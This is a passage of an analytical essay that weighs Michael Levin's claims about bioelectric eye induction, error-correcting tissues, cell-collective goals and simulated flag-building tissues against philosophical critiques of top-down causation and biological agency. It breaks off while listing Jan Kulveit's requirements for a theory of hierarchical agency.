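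Earlier work on *Xenopus* supports this claim about location but also shows that Pax6 can start complete eyes in a vertebrate. In the late 1990s, researchers injected Pax6 RNA into one cell of 16-cell embryos. Up to 10 percent of the embryos grew an ectopic eye with a lens, a pigmented layer and mature retinal cells. Six experiments yielded 35 such eyes, all in front of the point where the brain joins the spinal cord. When the researchers injected a cell on the belly side, none of 80 embryos showed any effect on eyes.

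Those 80 embryos are fairly weak evidence that Pax6 can never start an eye elsewhere in the body. If Pax6 started an eye in 1 percent of belly-side injections, there would still be a 45 percent chance of seeing none in 80. Pai and colleagues also treated far more of each embryo, injecting all four cells at the four-cell stage. A fair comparison would inject either Pax6 RNA or the faulty channel's RNA into the same cells of matched embryos.

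The Pax6 and organizer results have much more independent support than the electrical ones. Many laboratories have repeated the organizer experiment, and another group produced ectopic eye structures in *Xenopus* with the fruit fly's versions of Pax6. The voltage-induced eyes, the reported recruitment, the learning with tail eyes and the triggered frog tails all come from Levin's laboratory, and no other group appears to have published a full replication of the eye induction.

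*V-ATPase Proton Pumping Activity Is Required for Adult Zebrafish Appendage Regeneration* reports that zebrafish need the same kind of proton pump to regrow their fins, and the group that reviewed electric fields found that cells in regrowing axolotl tails pump out protons. Both findings support a role for the pump in regeneration, but neither repeats the experiment in which a pump restarted regrowth of a frog's tail.

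### Does the tissue correct its errors?

The researchers who induced the ectopic eyes did not disturb the process once an eye had begun to form, so the evidence on whether the process corrects errors is indirect.

A fixed cascade, in which each step starts the next, could produce the layers of the eye. The incomplete eyes fit this explanation better than they fit a strong tendency to correct errors. If the tissue were working toward a whole eye, a lens on its own should eventually gain a retina or disappear. Pai and colleagues scored the tadpoles at a single stage, so they could have missed a late correction, but they report no sign of one.

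Changing the voltage altered where Pax6 was active, and blocking Pax6 disrupted the voltage pattern in 76 percent of 25 embryos. The researchers interpret this as positive feedback, in which voltage and Pax6 strengthen each other. Such a loop could keep cells developing into an eye after a brief trigger, but unlike a thermostat's negative feedback, it does not correct errors.

Recruitment would be better evidence of correction if the number of recruited cells depended on how many were missing. Suppose a normal lens needs 1,000 cells, and researchers inject 50 cells in one embryo and 300 in another. A tissue that corrects the shortage should recruit 950 cells in the first and 700 in the second. If each injected cell instead converted three neighbours, the lenses would have 200 and 1,200 cells. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

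The normal size of the eyes is also ambiguous evidence of error correction. A chemical signal with a fixed range could divide an oversized eye-forming region into several normal eyes, or cells might stop growing after a set number of divisions. Older transplant experiments offer stronger evidence of correction in eyes. In the 1920s, Ross Harrison combined the lens of one salamander species with the eye cup, which forms the retina, of another that grew at a different rate. The two parts adjusted their growth to each other. This looks like error correction between neighbouring parts, though it doesn't require a target for the whole eye. Researchers could repeat the experiment on an electrically induced eye by replacing its lens with one that is too large or too small.

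The nerves of the tail eyes give little evidence that the eyes correct errors. Some ended at the stomach, where they didn't help the tadpole see. Growing nerve fibres follow local chemical cues, which could lead some to the spinal cord and others to the gut without any search for a useful connection. The tadpoles that learned did correct an error, since they received fewer shocks over time. But the whole animal made that correction, and the eye only had to send signals that the nervous system could use.

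Tail regrowth is the strongest candidate for a triggered process that also corrects errors. An hour in monensin can't specify how long the new tail should be, so the animal's own tissue must determine when to stop. To test whether the tissue corrects a shortfall, researchers could remove 2 millimetres of tail from some tadpoles and 6 from others, then give them all the same soak. If the treatment always added the same length, the tails would end up different lengths. If each tadpole regrew what it had lost, the tissue might be comparing the tail with a target, or cells at each position might have a fixed rule for how much to grow. Swapping the regrowing buds between the two groups could distinguish these explanations. A bud with a fixed rule would regrow the length missing at its old position, whereas one that responded to the shortfall would regrow the length missing at its new position.

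## How the goals of cells become the goals of tissues

If a regrowing tail does respond to how much tail is missing, it responds to a length of several millimetres, hundreds of times the width of a cell. No single cell could measure that length. Levin proposes that cells join their separate control loops into a larger one, which senses, compares and acts across the whole tissue.

### From one cell's error to a shared error

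Levin starts with a single control loop, such as the one by which a cell regulates its own acidity. *Bioelectric networks* proposes that gap junctions can join many such loops, in four steps:

1. Signals pass through gap junctions straight from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next.
2. The receiving cell can't tell where a signal came from. A hormone arriving from outside binds to a receptor on the cell's surface, so the cell can treat it as an outside signal. But calcium that arrives through a gap junction is no different from calcium the cell released itself. Levin calls this the "owner wiping property".
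3. One cell's stress becomes its neighbours' stress. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* defines stress as a response to the difference between a system's current state and its set-point. When stress molecules leak into neighbouring cells, those cells react as they would to an error of their own.
4. Measuring, comparing and acting come to span many cells, so that cells in one place can help to correct an error in another.

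Suppose one cell in a row of ten is injured and makes 10 units of a stress molecule. If the cell is isolated, it has to deal with the injury alone. If the molecule spreads evenly through gap junctions, each cell contains 1 unit, and all ten act until the stress is gone, without needing to detect which cell was injured.

Sharing can also hide an error. If five cells are too acidic and five are too alkaline by the same amount, complete sharing would leave every cell with a normal reading. Ten coupled cells that each regulate acidity will regulate the average acidity of the group, which is a larger goal of the same kind. To regulate the number of fingers on a limb, cells would also need to maintain differences between places and relate them to the right anatomy. Real gap junctions open and close with voltage, so tissues can maintain such differences, but this does not explain where an anatomical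 set-point comes from.

### The cognitive light cone

Levin's "cognitive light cone" is how far in space and time a system's goals can extend. The term comes from physics, where a light cone marks the region of space and time that an event could affect. A cell that regulates its acidity works towards a state a few micrometres across, which it might restore within minutes. A salamander's regrowing limb works towards a shape that is centimetres long and takes weeks to reach. A person can have goals for the whole planet that extend beyond their own death.

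The cone describes a system's goals, not everything it detects or affects. A person can see a distant star but can't work towards moving it. A volcano can cool the climate for years, but it has no set-point for temperature, so it has no cone.

Levin uses the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food to show how a group of cells can have a larger cognitive light cone than any of its members. Skin cells on the paw touch the lever, and cells in the gut absorb the food. No single cell has both experiences, so the memory linking them belongs to the rat.

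Researchers would have to disturb distant or future states and check whether the system corrects them to find the size of its cone. The cone therefore summarises the results of such tests but doesn't explain how the system makes the corrections.

### Which steps have evidence?

Biologists have good evidence that gap junctions pass current and small molecules, and that blocking them can change how many heads a flatworm regrows. The loss of ownership and the shared set-point are hypotheses. *Bioelectric networks* says only that how collectives direct their parts is "likely related" to the properties of gap junctions.

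There is better evidence that cells make some decisions together. When researchers disrupted electrical signals in a group of tadpoles, the pigment cells came to resemble melanoma in some animals and stayed normal in others, but no tadpole had a mixture. In chick embryos, disrupting the signals that distinguish left from right can switch on the gene *Sonic hedgehog* on the wrong side of a structure in the early embryo, or on both sides. But the cells on each side still switch together, so the gene doesn't come on in a speckled pattern.

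Cells could reach the same agreement through a spreading chemical that each one detected as an outside signal. To test whether coupled cells lose track of where a signal came from, researchers could raise calcium in one of two coupled cells and measure how the second responds to the calcium that leaks in. They could then produce an equal rise from the second cell's own stores. If the two responses differed, the second cell would have some way to tell the sources apart.

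Levin's account predicts that cancer can start when cells lose their coupling and go back to living like single-celled organisms. Researchers in his laboratory have suppressed tumours in frogs by changing the electrical state of cells. This result fits the prediction but doesn't show that cancer usually starts with lost coupling.

### Simulated cells that must build a flag to stay alive

Levin's group has also used neural cellular automata to study how goals scale. These are grids like the Game of Life, except that a copy of the same small artificial neural network determines each cell's next change. Modellers can evolve the network by keeping the versions that build a chosen pattern best, altering them slightly and repeating.

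*The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* (Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, 2023) tests such cells on the French flag problem, a standard puzzle in developmental biology in which a uniform tissue has to divide itself into blue, white and red stripes. Each cell starts blue, with 70 units of energy, and loses 0.8 at every step. Without new energy, it would run out and die at about step 88. A cell receives more energy the closer its stripe is to the target.

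In the simulation by Pio-Lopez and colleagues, cells pass a signalling molecule through gap junctions. A cell is red when its level of the molecule is below 5, white from 5 to 10, and blue above 10. Cells can also exchange a "stress" molecule that has no built-in effect. Over 250 generations, selection favoured the tissues with the most cells of the right colour during 100 steps of development. In the tissue studied most closely, an average of 94.4 percent of cells had the right colour, compared with about 33 percent for a tissue that stays blue.

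This tissue could also repair itself. At step 110, the researchers turned two columns of the red stripe white, and the tissue restored them within 10 steps. After some disturbance in the white stripe, 95.1 percent of the cells had the right colour at step 200. Selection had never included an injury or any step after 100. But the tissue died when the researchers turned the whole red stripe white.

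The cells received information about the target throughout their lives. Their energy supply depended on how complete their stripe was, and each cell's network also received as input the difference between the size of the cell's group and the correct size of a stripe. The modellers therefore supplied an anatomical set-point and a sensor for it, as well as the cells' need for energy, and the cells had to evolve a way to use this information.

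The evidence for shared stress was mixed. Removing stress from the main tissue lowered its average score to 67.3 percent. But of ten successful tissues that had evolved separately, this was the only one that died without stress, and three scored better without it. When the target pattern changed during development, the tissue that depended on stress scored 89.2 percent, while the other nine averaged 73 percent. Pio-Lopez and colleagues suggest that stress helps tissues adapt, but this one tissue may have done better for another reason. In a different model, *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* (Shreesha and Levin, 2024) found that sharing stress made simulated cells more efficient at reaching a target shape.

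The flag model also led to an experiment on living flatworms. When the simulation ran for 1,000 steps, the tissue sometimes began to rearrange itself long after the flag was finished. The researchers looked for similar late changes in 181 planarians that had regrown without heads after three days in a drug. Between 4 and 18 weeks after cutting, 22 percent of the worms changed shape without further injury, and 61 percent of those regained a normal body with one head.

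This discovery about planarians was surprising, but it only weakly supports the model. The simulated tissue started with a nearly correct pattern, departed from it and returned, whereas the worms started with an abnormal body that had been stable for weeks. The model does not represent heads or the drug, so it could not predict how many worms would change or when.

### Cells that receive no information about the target

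In *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence*, Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024) removed the rewards cells receive during life. Their cells have no energy to maintain and receive no information about how well the tissue is doing. Selection depends on how well the tissue, an 8×8 grid of cells, matches the Czech flag after 25 steps.

The genome has two parts. Structural genes set the starting state of each of the 64 cells, and functional genes set the neural network that every cell uses. Each cell's state is a short list of numbers, which changes at every step according to

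c(t + 1) = c(t) + a(t) + ξ(t)

where c is the state, a is the action the network chooses and ξ is random noise. The researchers varied the probability that a cell carries out its chosen action, which they call its competency level. At zero, the cells do nothing, so the structural genes have to specify the flag directly. At one, the cells carry out every action. This measures how reliably a cell acts, which is narrower than an ability to reach a goal of its own.

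Without noise, evolution was fastest when the cells did nothing. With a noise level of 0.375 or 0.5, passive cells never solved the problem within 2,000 generations, while active cells could. Accumulated noise explains much of this difference. If nothing corrects the noise, 25 random changes of typical size 0.5 add up to a typical drift of 0.5 × √25 = 2.5. The numbers in a cell's state can only range from −3 to 3, so many cells will have the wrong colour by the end of development, however good their starting states were. Passive cells cannot succeed in such conditions, so the comparison was almost bound to favour active cells.

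At noise levels of 0.25 and above, evolution was fastest at an intermediate competency level, with cells carrying out about half of their actions. Hartl and colleagues suspect this is because early networks are nearly random, so cells that always follow them destroy good starting patterns.

Active cells also adapted faster to new targets. Tissues that had evolved to build the Czech flag could switch to some other simple flags in 10 to 20 generations, whereas evolving the Czech flag from scratch took hundreds.

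Cells in the model also lose ownership of their signals. Each cell's network averages signals from the cell and its neighbours before choosing an action, so the cell can't distinguish its own state from theirs. The tissues still built and maintained flags, so cells don't need to track whose signal is whose to make a pattern. To find out whether losing that information helps, researchers would have to compare these cells with others that keep it.

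### How competent cells hide faulty genes

If cells correct errors during development, errors in an animal's genes may be hidden from selection. *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model* (Shreesha and Levin, 2023) uses a simple model to study how this correction affects evolution. Each virtual embryo is a row of cells numbered by its structural genes, and its fitness depends on how well the numbers form a steady gradient. One version of the model measures fitness on the row exactly as the genes specify it, and the other measures it after the cells have interacted.

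An embryo of five cells in a row is enough to illustrate the effect. The best order is 1 2 3 4 5, and the embryo scores one point for each pair of cells in the right order, up to a maximum of ten. Suppose neighbouring cells can swap places when they are in the wrong order, up to a fixed number of swaps.

| Order in the genes | Score with no swaps | Score with up to 2 swaps | Score with up to 3 swaps |
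|---|---|---|---|
| 1 3 2 4 5 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 1 2 5 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

Without swaps, the embryo with the better genes has a two-point advantage in selection. With two swaps the advantage falls to one point, and with three it disappears because both embryos end up with perfect bodies. Both sets of genes then pass to the next generation equally often.

Competence also changes which mutations are useful. If an embryo's genes specify the order 3 1 2 5 4 and its cells can make only two swaps, a mutation that allows a third swap is as useful as one that corrects the order of a pair in the genes. The extra swap will also help with faults that appear later. Selection may therefore improve the cells' ability to correct errors while the structural genes continue to specify a poor order.

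Hartl and colleagues measured this effect by switching off the cells' actions at intervals during evolution and scoring the pattern that the structural genes produced alone. In tissues that evolved with active cells, this score stayed far below the score of the finished flag, so selection had produced good flags from poor starting patterns.

The structural genes did improve slowly, because the model gave a small bonus for each step at which the flag was complete, and a tissue that started closer to the flag finished it sooner. In the example with five cells, a penalty for each swap would have the same effect, since the embryo with better genes would need fewer swaps. Masking is therefore complete only when how much correction a tissue needs doesn't affect its fitness. As the structural genes improved, the tissues also became less able to withstand noise, which suggests that their cells had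 become worse at correcting errors.

Masking can help a species, as in Levin's example of a displaced eye, where correction lets a useful mutation survive despite its harmful side effect. But it also lets purely harmful mutations build up unseen, and these could cause trouble if correction later fails. Biologists could test for this buildup by blocking correction in two related animal species, one whose embryos correct errors well and one whose embryos correct them poorly. If masking is important in nature, more hidden faults should appear in the species that normally corrects well.

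### A face that loses its eyes

Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2025) used a similar model in *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness* to propose a theory of ageing. They evolved cells to build a smiling face on a 16×16 grid in 35 steps, then let the tissue run for 1,500. Most faces gradually deteriorated. Some lost one eye after 600 to 700 steps and the other by about step 900, while the round outline lasted much longer.

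The researchers then damaged the cells in different ways over 1,000 steps. When they gradually closed the gap junctions, the face held together until about half were closed and then quickly broke down. When they made the cells' actions less and less reliable, the face lasted until about step 800, when cells were carrying out fewer than 1 percent of their actions. Most faces survived small random changes to the neural network at every step.

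Pio-Lopez and colleagues conclude that damage speeds up ageing but is not its main cause. They argue that a tissue starts to fall apart once it has reached its developmental goal and has no new one, even without noise. But the 1,500-step simulation had a constant noise level of 0.125, so its results could reflect either the loss of a goal or a slow failure to correct noise.

The face may also decay because the tissue never had a goal of maintaining it for 1,500 steps. Selection rewarded the tissue for building a face and keeping it until step 35, and nothing after that affected which networks survived. Biologists have long given a similar explanation for ageing, that natural selection has less effect on what happens to animals after they reproduce.

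The French flag tissue lasted much better. On average, 87.7 percent of its cells were still correct after 1,000 steps, although selection had covered only 100 steps. One important difference is that its cells kept receiving energy and size information that depended on the target, while the cells in the ageing model had no such information. The face was also a more complicated pattern, so a fair test would give the same signals to cells building the face and check whether the face lasted longer.

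### What can simulations like these prove?

The simulations show that local rules, together with selection for a global pattern, can produce tissues that repair themselves. Hartl's cells respond only to their own states and those of their neighbours, yet they can maintain a flag for much longer than the 25 steps over which they evolved. These results are evidence against the view that repair requires a central controller or a cell with a plan of the whole.

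The models show how cells could come to maintain a pattern, but not why a body would have that pattern as its goal. The modellers supplied the pattern themselves by scoring every tissue against a picture of a flag or a face. Levin could reply that natural selection also acts on whole bodies, since an animal with a badly formed gut dies however well its individual cells regulate their acidity. This is a good defence of selecting for a global result, but natural selection has no picture to compare animals with. It favours whatever body survives and reproduces.

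It is also doubtful that the cells' energy goals became the goal of forming the flag in the 2023 model. If a factory pays its workers only when they finish a car, their desire for wages helps explain why they build cars, but it didn't become the car's design. The owner chose what they would build, and could have paid them to build boats. Similarly, Pio-Lopez and colleagues could have rewarded the cells for a different pattern without changing the cells' need for energy.

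The cells' own goals seem even less important in Hartl's model. Its cells have no energy to maintain, and the researchers identified no other goal for them separate from the tissue's, yet the tissue corrects errors. So tissues can have goals even if their cells do not, at least in a simulation. Living cells do regulate themselves, but whether their tissues' goals evolved from that regulation is a historical question.

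A more informative simulation would select for a useful function, such as carrying food from one edge of the grid to cells at the other, without specifying an anatomy. If tissues evolved several different shapes that worked, researchers could damage each one and watch how it recovered. A tissue that formed any working shape after damage would have the goal of delivering food. If it returned to its earlier shape even when another would work as well, it would have acquired an anatomical goal that the modellers didn't choose.

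## Do higher levels steer at all? Rival accounts

The simulated tissues could repair a flag even though each cell responded only to itself and its neighbours. If the cells' responses fully explain the repair, it is hard to see what effect the tissue itself has. That is a problem for Levin's claim that higher levels steer lower ones, because a tissue can't steer its cells without affecting them.

### If the cells cause everything, what can a tissue cause?

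The philosopher Jaegwon Kim asked how a decision could move an arm if the firing of neurons already accounts for the movement. His causal exclusion argument applies just as well to tissues:

1. The physical states of cells and their surroundings are enough to cause whatever the cells do next.
2. The state of a tissue depends entirely on its cells, but it is not identical to any one arrangement of them, because different arrangements can give the same tissue state.
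3. An event with a sufficient cause has no second, separate cause, except in rare coincidences such as two bullets hitting the same heart at once.
4. So the state of the tissue causes nothing.

Levin does not dispute the first premise. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) say that every goal-directed activity, in people as much as in tissues, has an underlying physical mechanism.

But the same reasoning would imply that cells cause nothing either, since they are made of molecules, and molecules of atoms. Anyone who uses the argument against tissues would also have to deny that viruses cause flu.

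The usual reply disputes the third premise, drawing on the philosopher James Woodward. In his interventionist account, one thing causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second. Two descriptions of the same situation can both meet this standard without competing. Suppose a tissue has ten cells, each either on or off, and grows whenever at least six are on. Today cells 1 to 6 are on, so it grows. A list of all ten cells' states gives a sufficient cause, but it wrongly suggests that this particular arrangement matters. The tissue would also have grown with cell 7 on instead of cell 6, and 386 of the 1,024 possible arrangements would have produced growth. "At least six cells are on" identifies what would have to change to stop the growth. Philosophers call such higher-level explanations more "proportionate" (Robertson and Wilson 2024, *Levels of Explanation*).

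Nobody can change the state of a tissue while holding all its cells fixed, so critics object that no experiment could isolate the tissue's own contribution. But the same is true of anything made of parts. The cells' states make up the tissue's state, so they are not a rival cause to rule out. An experimenter can instead produce the same tissue state by different molecular means and see whether the same result follows. The two-headed flatworm experiments come fairly close to this, since treatments aimed at gap junctions and at ion channels could both change the number of heads. A stricter test would check that both treatments gave the same voltage pattern before comparing the bodies.

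The philosophers Carl Craver and William Bechtel agree that wholes matter, but they think the term "top-down causation" misleadingly describes how. They are concerned with levels of mechanism, where a thing is at a lower level than a whole only if it is a working part of that whole. A cause is normally distinct from its effect, but a whole is not distinct from its parts. For example, the beating of a heart does not cause its chambers to contract in order, because the beating is that ordered contraction. In *Levels*, Craver therefore calls causation between levels of mechanism "conceptually awkward", though he accepts causation between things of different sizes, such as a louse biting a whale.

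Craver and Bechtel break apparent top-down causation into ordinary causes within a level and constitution, the relation between a whole and the parts that make it up. In the flatworms, a drug closes gap junctions, which changes the current between cells and so the voltage of each cell. These are ordinary causes. The new voltages constitute the new pattern, much as letters constitute a word. They also change gene activity, and the cells build a second head without the pattern acting on any cell from above.

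This analysis seems right, and Levin can accept most of it. In a tissue of a thousand cells, each cell is affected by the other 999, which are not parts of it. "The tissue steers the cell" can mean that the rest of the tissue steers it. The case of the tail that became a limb does not need even this rewording, because the flank was the graft's neighbour and never contained it in the way a heart contains its chambers.

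Even sceptics about agency accept this kind of influence. In *Biological agency*, the biologists DiFrisco and Gawne point out that a tissue's stiffness affects how fast its cells move past one another and which genes they switch on, and that those genes in turn affect the stiffness. They call this downward causation and think ordinary experiments can investigate all of it.

Craver makes another point that is harder to reconcile with Levin's account. Levels of mechanism are local, so two things can be compared by level only within a particular mechanism. There may be no answer to whether a hormone in the blood is above or below a muscle in the thigh. On this view, the sequence from molecules to cells, tissues and organs is a convenient simplification, and a claim about "every level" has to be checked separately for each mechanism.

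### Guidance from a surrounding field

The biologist Daniel McShea agrees that larger things steer smaller ones, but his view casts doubt on whether the smaller things need targets of their own. In *Recent Research*, a summary of his work, he says that every goal-directed system consists of a small entity inside a larger "field". For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound spreading out from the target ship.

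Applied to the parts of a body, the argument would go like this:

1. A goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that directs it without fixing each step.
2. After a disturbance, it gets back on course because the field also reaches the place where the disturbance left it.
3. The guidance therefore comes from the field, and a cell could behave in a goal-directed way without having a set-point.

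McShea still calls the thing inside the field goal-directed, and adds in *Freedom and purpose in biology* (2016) that it must be partly free to wander and partly under the field's direction. A train can't leave its rails, so it has no errors to correct, and a leaf in a gale is blown about without correcting its course. A torpedo is in between, because it can return to its course after a wave knocks it off.

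McShea calls this arrangement upper-directedness, and Levin describes earlier work on it as part of a "definitive discussion" of goals. But the two differ over where the target is. Levin and Resnik argue that fields "do not suffice", because one also has to understand how cells interpret them in light of past experience and preferred future states.

The fish keratocytes support Levin up to a point, since whole cells and fragments crawled in opposite directions in the same electric field. McShea's account of ships faces a similar difficulty. Although a captain seems to steer a ship from inside, McShea suggests that the field directing the ship as a whole is the Earth's magnetic field or a satellite signal. But two ships can use the same satellites and sail to different ports because they have different orders on board. The keratocytes, however, need only an internal rule for responding to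 the field. A torpedo also has a built-in rule, such as turning toward the louder side, and this rule contains no record of where the target is.

Cells that return to their normal volume in dilute fluid are a better case for Levin, because nothing in the fluid indicates what that volume should be. McShea could answer that the cell is the field, and that it guides the salt and water inside it. That description is reasonable, but it places the set-point in the cell, as Levin does.

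To tell competent parts from merely guided ones, researchers could give them a misleading field. Suppose cells normally stop where an attractive chemical is most concentrated, and researchers move that peak 200 micrometres to one side. Cells that only follow the chemical should stop 200 micrometres from their usual place. If they stop only 60 micrometres away, something has corrected 70 percent of the error. The cells may have a target of their own, or they may be following a second field that nobody noticed. The researchers would therefore need to list the possible fields in advance and block them one at a time. Otherwise, a defender of McShea could explain any correction by proposing another field.

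Moving against the field for a while would be another sign of competence. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, proposes measuring agency by how well a system resolves conflicts between its parts, which can require giving up a short-term gain. If a cell backed away from a barrier and got around it faster than random jostling would allow, it would be doing more than following an attraction.

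Almost none of the tissue experiments described so far included a test of this kind. The tadpoles' displaced jaws, for example, took abnormal paths to the right places, but signals from neighbouring organs could have guided them there. McShea's account therefore remains a possible explanation for most tissues, although it is less convincing for single cells that regulate their own chemistry.

### Control without anyone at the top

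Levin and McShea both describe something larger directing something smaller. Bechtel and the philosopher Leonardo Bich doubt that control in organisms is so orderly. They separate the mechanisms that do the body's work, such as making proteins or moving muscles, from control mechanisms, which measure conditions and adjust that work. They argue that control mechanisms overlap, with several acting on the same mechanism and on one another, and none in overall control. They call this arrangement a heterarchy. If higher levels steered lower ones, one would expect a pyramid instead, with each control mechanism controlled by one above it.

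Blood sugar regulation is a good example. When sugar rises after a meal, beta cells in the pancreas release insulin, which makes muscle and fat take up sugar and the liver store it. When sugar falls, nearby alpha cells release glucagon, which makes the liver release sugar. But the gut also releases hormones that increase the insulin response when food arrives. The brain influences the pancreas through nerves and can raise blood sugar quickly by triggering the release of adrenaline. The liver also responds to sugar directly.

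The brain runs on sugar that the other organs regulate, and a large overdose of insulin can leave a person unconscious, so it is hard to place the brain at the top. The brain, pancreas and liver are also all organs, and none contains another. The islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin and glucagon, are only one or two percent of the pancreas, yet they adjust the fuel supply of the whole body, so if anything a small part is steering a large whole.

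Overlapping control also makes it harder to say where a set-point is. Suppose the insulin loop pulls blood sugar down whenever it is above r₁, and the glucagon loop pushes it up whenever it is below r₂, where r₂ is higher than r₁. If their strengths are G₁ and G₂, the two balance at a level p where

G₁(p − r₁) = G₂(r₂ − p), so p = (G₁r₁ + G₂r₂)/(G₁ + G₂)

As an invented example, if the insulin loop had a set-point of 5 millimoles per litre and the glucagon loop had a set-point of 6, and the insulin loop were twice as strong, blood glucose would settle at about 5.3. It would return there after a disturbance, although neither loop has that set-point and the number is not recorded anywhere in the body. Similarly, a tissue might return reliably to a shape that is not recorded anywhere. A researcher could still change where such a system settles by adjusting its parts. For example, raising the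 insulin loop's set-point from 5 to 6 would move the glucose balance to 6.

Heterarchy is a serious problem for extending Powers's hierarchy to the whole body, because his loops pass set-points down a chain of command. It is less of a problem for Levin's looser idea of deforming an option space, because several controllers can simultaneously change the gradients a cell follows and how much effort each option takes. McMillen and Levin describe the layers of living things as both cooperating and competing.

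The blood sugar case does undermine the word "higher". Insulin changes what is easy for a muscle cell to do, but it comes from a few cells in another organ. Controllers in the body can be larger than what they control, smaller, or about the same size. So "parts of the body steer one another" describes adult physiology better than "higher levels steer lower ones". The organizer, a small group of cells that patterns a whole frog, suggests that embryos are no closer to a hierarchy.

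### Does talk of agency lead to new experiments?

DiFrisco and Gawne raise a more practical objection. Their main target is the view that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, which Levin does not hold. But they also ask what the concept contributes to research, and he has to answer that too. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. In organisms without complex nervous systems, apparent goals are adaptations. Natural selection explains why they exist, and physiology explains how they work.
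2. Behaviour alone does not reveal what a system's goal is. If a stem cell dies instead of specialising, nobody can say whether dying was its goal.
3. A concept earns a place in research by yielding testable predictions that existing explanations do not.
4. Agency has yielded none, so biologists can do without it.

To support the second step, DiFrisco and Gawne observe that animals reach death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, so death would count as a goal by Nagel's two marks. Testing for error correction rules this example out. Feeding a starving animal postpones its death, and nothing in the animal then acts to undo the delay. Blood sugar is different, because extra sugar triggers the release of extra insulin. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that evolved feedback of this kind exists, and they mention a cell's control of its acidity. So they largely accept cybernetic goals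 in cells, though they may object to the name.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that DiFrisco and Gawne have made a category error, because agency is a phenomenon to be explained, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice, and not a competing explanation. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not which way a hare will turn. This is a fair defence of the word "agency". But if agency is the thing to be explained, it can't also explain why a wound heals, and DiFrisco and Gawne can still ask what calling the wound an agent would add to studying it.

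The dispute remains unsettled. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept and that applying it throughout biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to all life. Using "goal" in the cybernetic sense avoids that risk but leaves the question about research open.

### Has the idea of nested goals led to discoveries?

Levin's distinctive claim is that goals are nested, with some at every level. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, find that the levels differ. They ask whether something would survive and reproduce if it were removed from its place and put elsewhere in its normal environment. Many cells would, at least for a time, and so would most organisms and many insect colonies. A gene would not, and most tissues and organs would die unless a surgeon connected them to a blood supply. Bourrat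 and Barron conclude that cells, organisms and colonies are candidates for having goals, while tissues and organs are generally poor candidates.

If this is right, goals are missing at the levels where Levin does most of his work. But Bourrat and Barron consider only the goals of survival and reproduction, and a part can regulate something without being able to live alone. Surgeons treat some people with diabetes by infusing islets from a donor's pancreas into the liver, and some of these patients no longer need to inject insulin. The islets depend on the liver's blood supply, but they still correct blood sugar in a new location and without their original nerves. So Bourrat and Barron's test is too strict for set-points, although it is a good reason not to assume that every level has a goal.

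They also separate whether something has a goal from whether it helps to describe it as having one. Goal-based explanations can be shorter and suggest hypotheses, but can also leave out important details. Thinking about a tissue's goals could therefore lead to an experiment even if the tissue had no goals.

Levin and Resnik say that this way of thinking has already led to discoveries that could not be made just by knowing the genes and proteins involved. They cite the ectopic eyes in frogs and a 24-hour treatment that led a vertebrate leg to regrow over the next year and a half. They regard a large result from a small intervention as a sign that researchers have found the right level at which to deal with a system.

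Researchers could have designed both the eye and leg experiments without the idea of nested goals. A dye had shown that the future eye region has an unusual voltage, so producing a similar voltage elsewhere was an obvious next step, and geneticists had done the equivalent with Pax6. The leg treatment, in adult frogs, used five drugs with familiar purposes such as reducing inflammation and scarring. Getting a large result from a small intervention doesn't show that the system has a goal. A match can burn down a forest, and a single command can start a long subroutine. The methylene blue that triggered the formation of nerve tissue in newts also supplied very little information.

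The flatworms are a stronger case. Looking for an altered body plan in a worm with a normal body is an unusual step, and the idea of a stored target suggests it. Someone who knew about chemical switches with two stable states might have thought of it too, but the stored target gave a specific reason to cut up worms that looked healthy. Even so, the experiment relied on a target only at the level of the tissue or the whole worm, so it would have made just as much sense if the cells had no goals.

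McMillen and Levin also mention training gene networks the way one trains an animal. A geneticist would probably not have thought of that, so borrowing from psychology was useful, but the example again concerns a single level. The best candidate for a discovery that came from nesting is the late reshaping of headless flatworms. Researchers looked for it because of the flag simulation, in which both the cells and the tissue had goals. But a simulation of cells without goals could have shown the same late changes, and the search only required watching the worms for longer than usual.

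So DiFrisco and Gawne are wrong if they mean that thinking about goals has never been productive, but they are right that thinking about nesting has not been productive so far. Levin and Resnik reasonably say that an approach's productivity becomes clear only over decades, and they point to a larger body of work than these examples. Judging what a mechanistic biologist would have thought of is also partly guesswork. A prediction derived from nesting before the experiment would be more convincing.

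One such prediction is that a rough signal to a tissue should be good enough if the cells correct errors themselves. The frog evidence is not encouraging, since eyes formed at only one of four concentrations in the sodium experiment. Researchers could test the prediction in flatworms by finding the range of drug doses that produces two well-formed heads, then repeating the experiment with a second drug that slightly slows cell movement. If the cells only follow the signal, slowing them should harm the heads about equally at every dose. If they use their movement to make up for a poor signal, slowing them should do little harm at the best dose and much more near the ends of the range.

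## Mathematical theories of agents composed of agents

A mathematical theory of nested goals would make it easier to derive predictions from them. Game theory describes how agents at the same level interact, such as two companies or two countries. It is much less useful for describing how a company interacts with its employees, or a tissue with its cells.

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague on systems that combine people and AI, thinks this gap matters in many fields. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, asks for a theory of superagents, which are agents composed of subagents. He has three requirements:

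1. Agents at every level are the same type of mathematical object. If the members of a group are agents but their vote produces a contract, the theory stops after one step, because a contract cannot vote in a larger group.
2. The theory can describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and superagents that gain agency at their subagents' expense.
3. The objects represent intention, meaning something like beliefs and goals. These include goals about other levels, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

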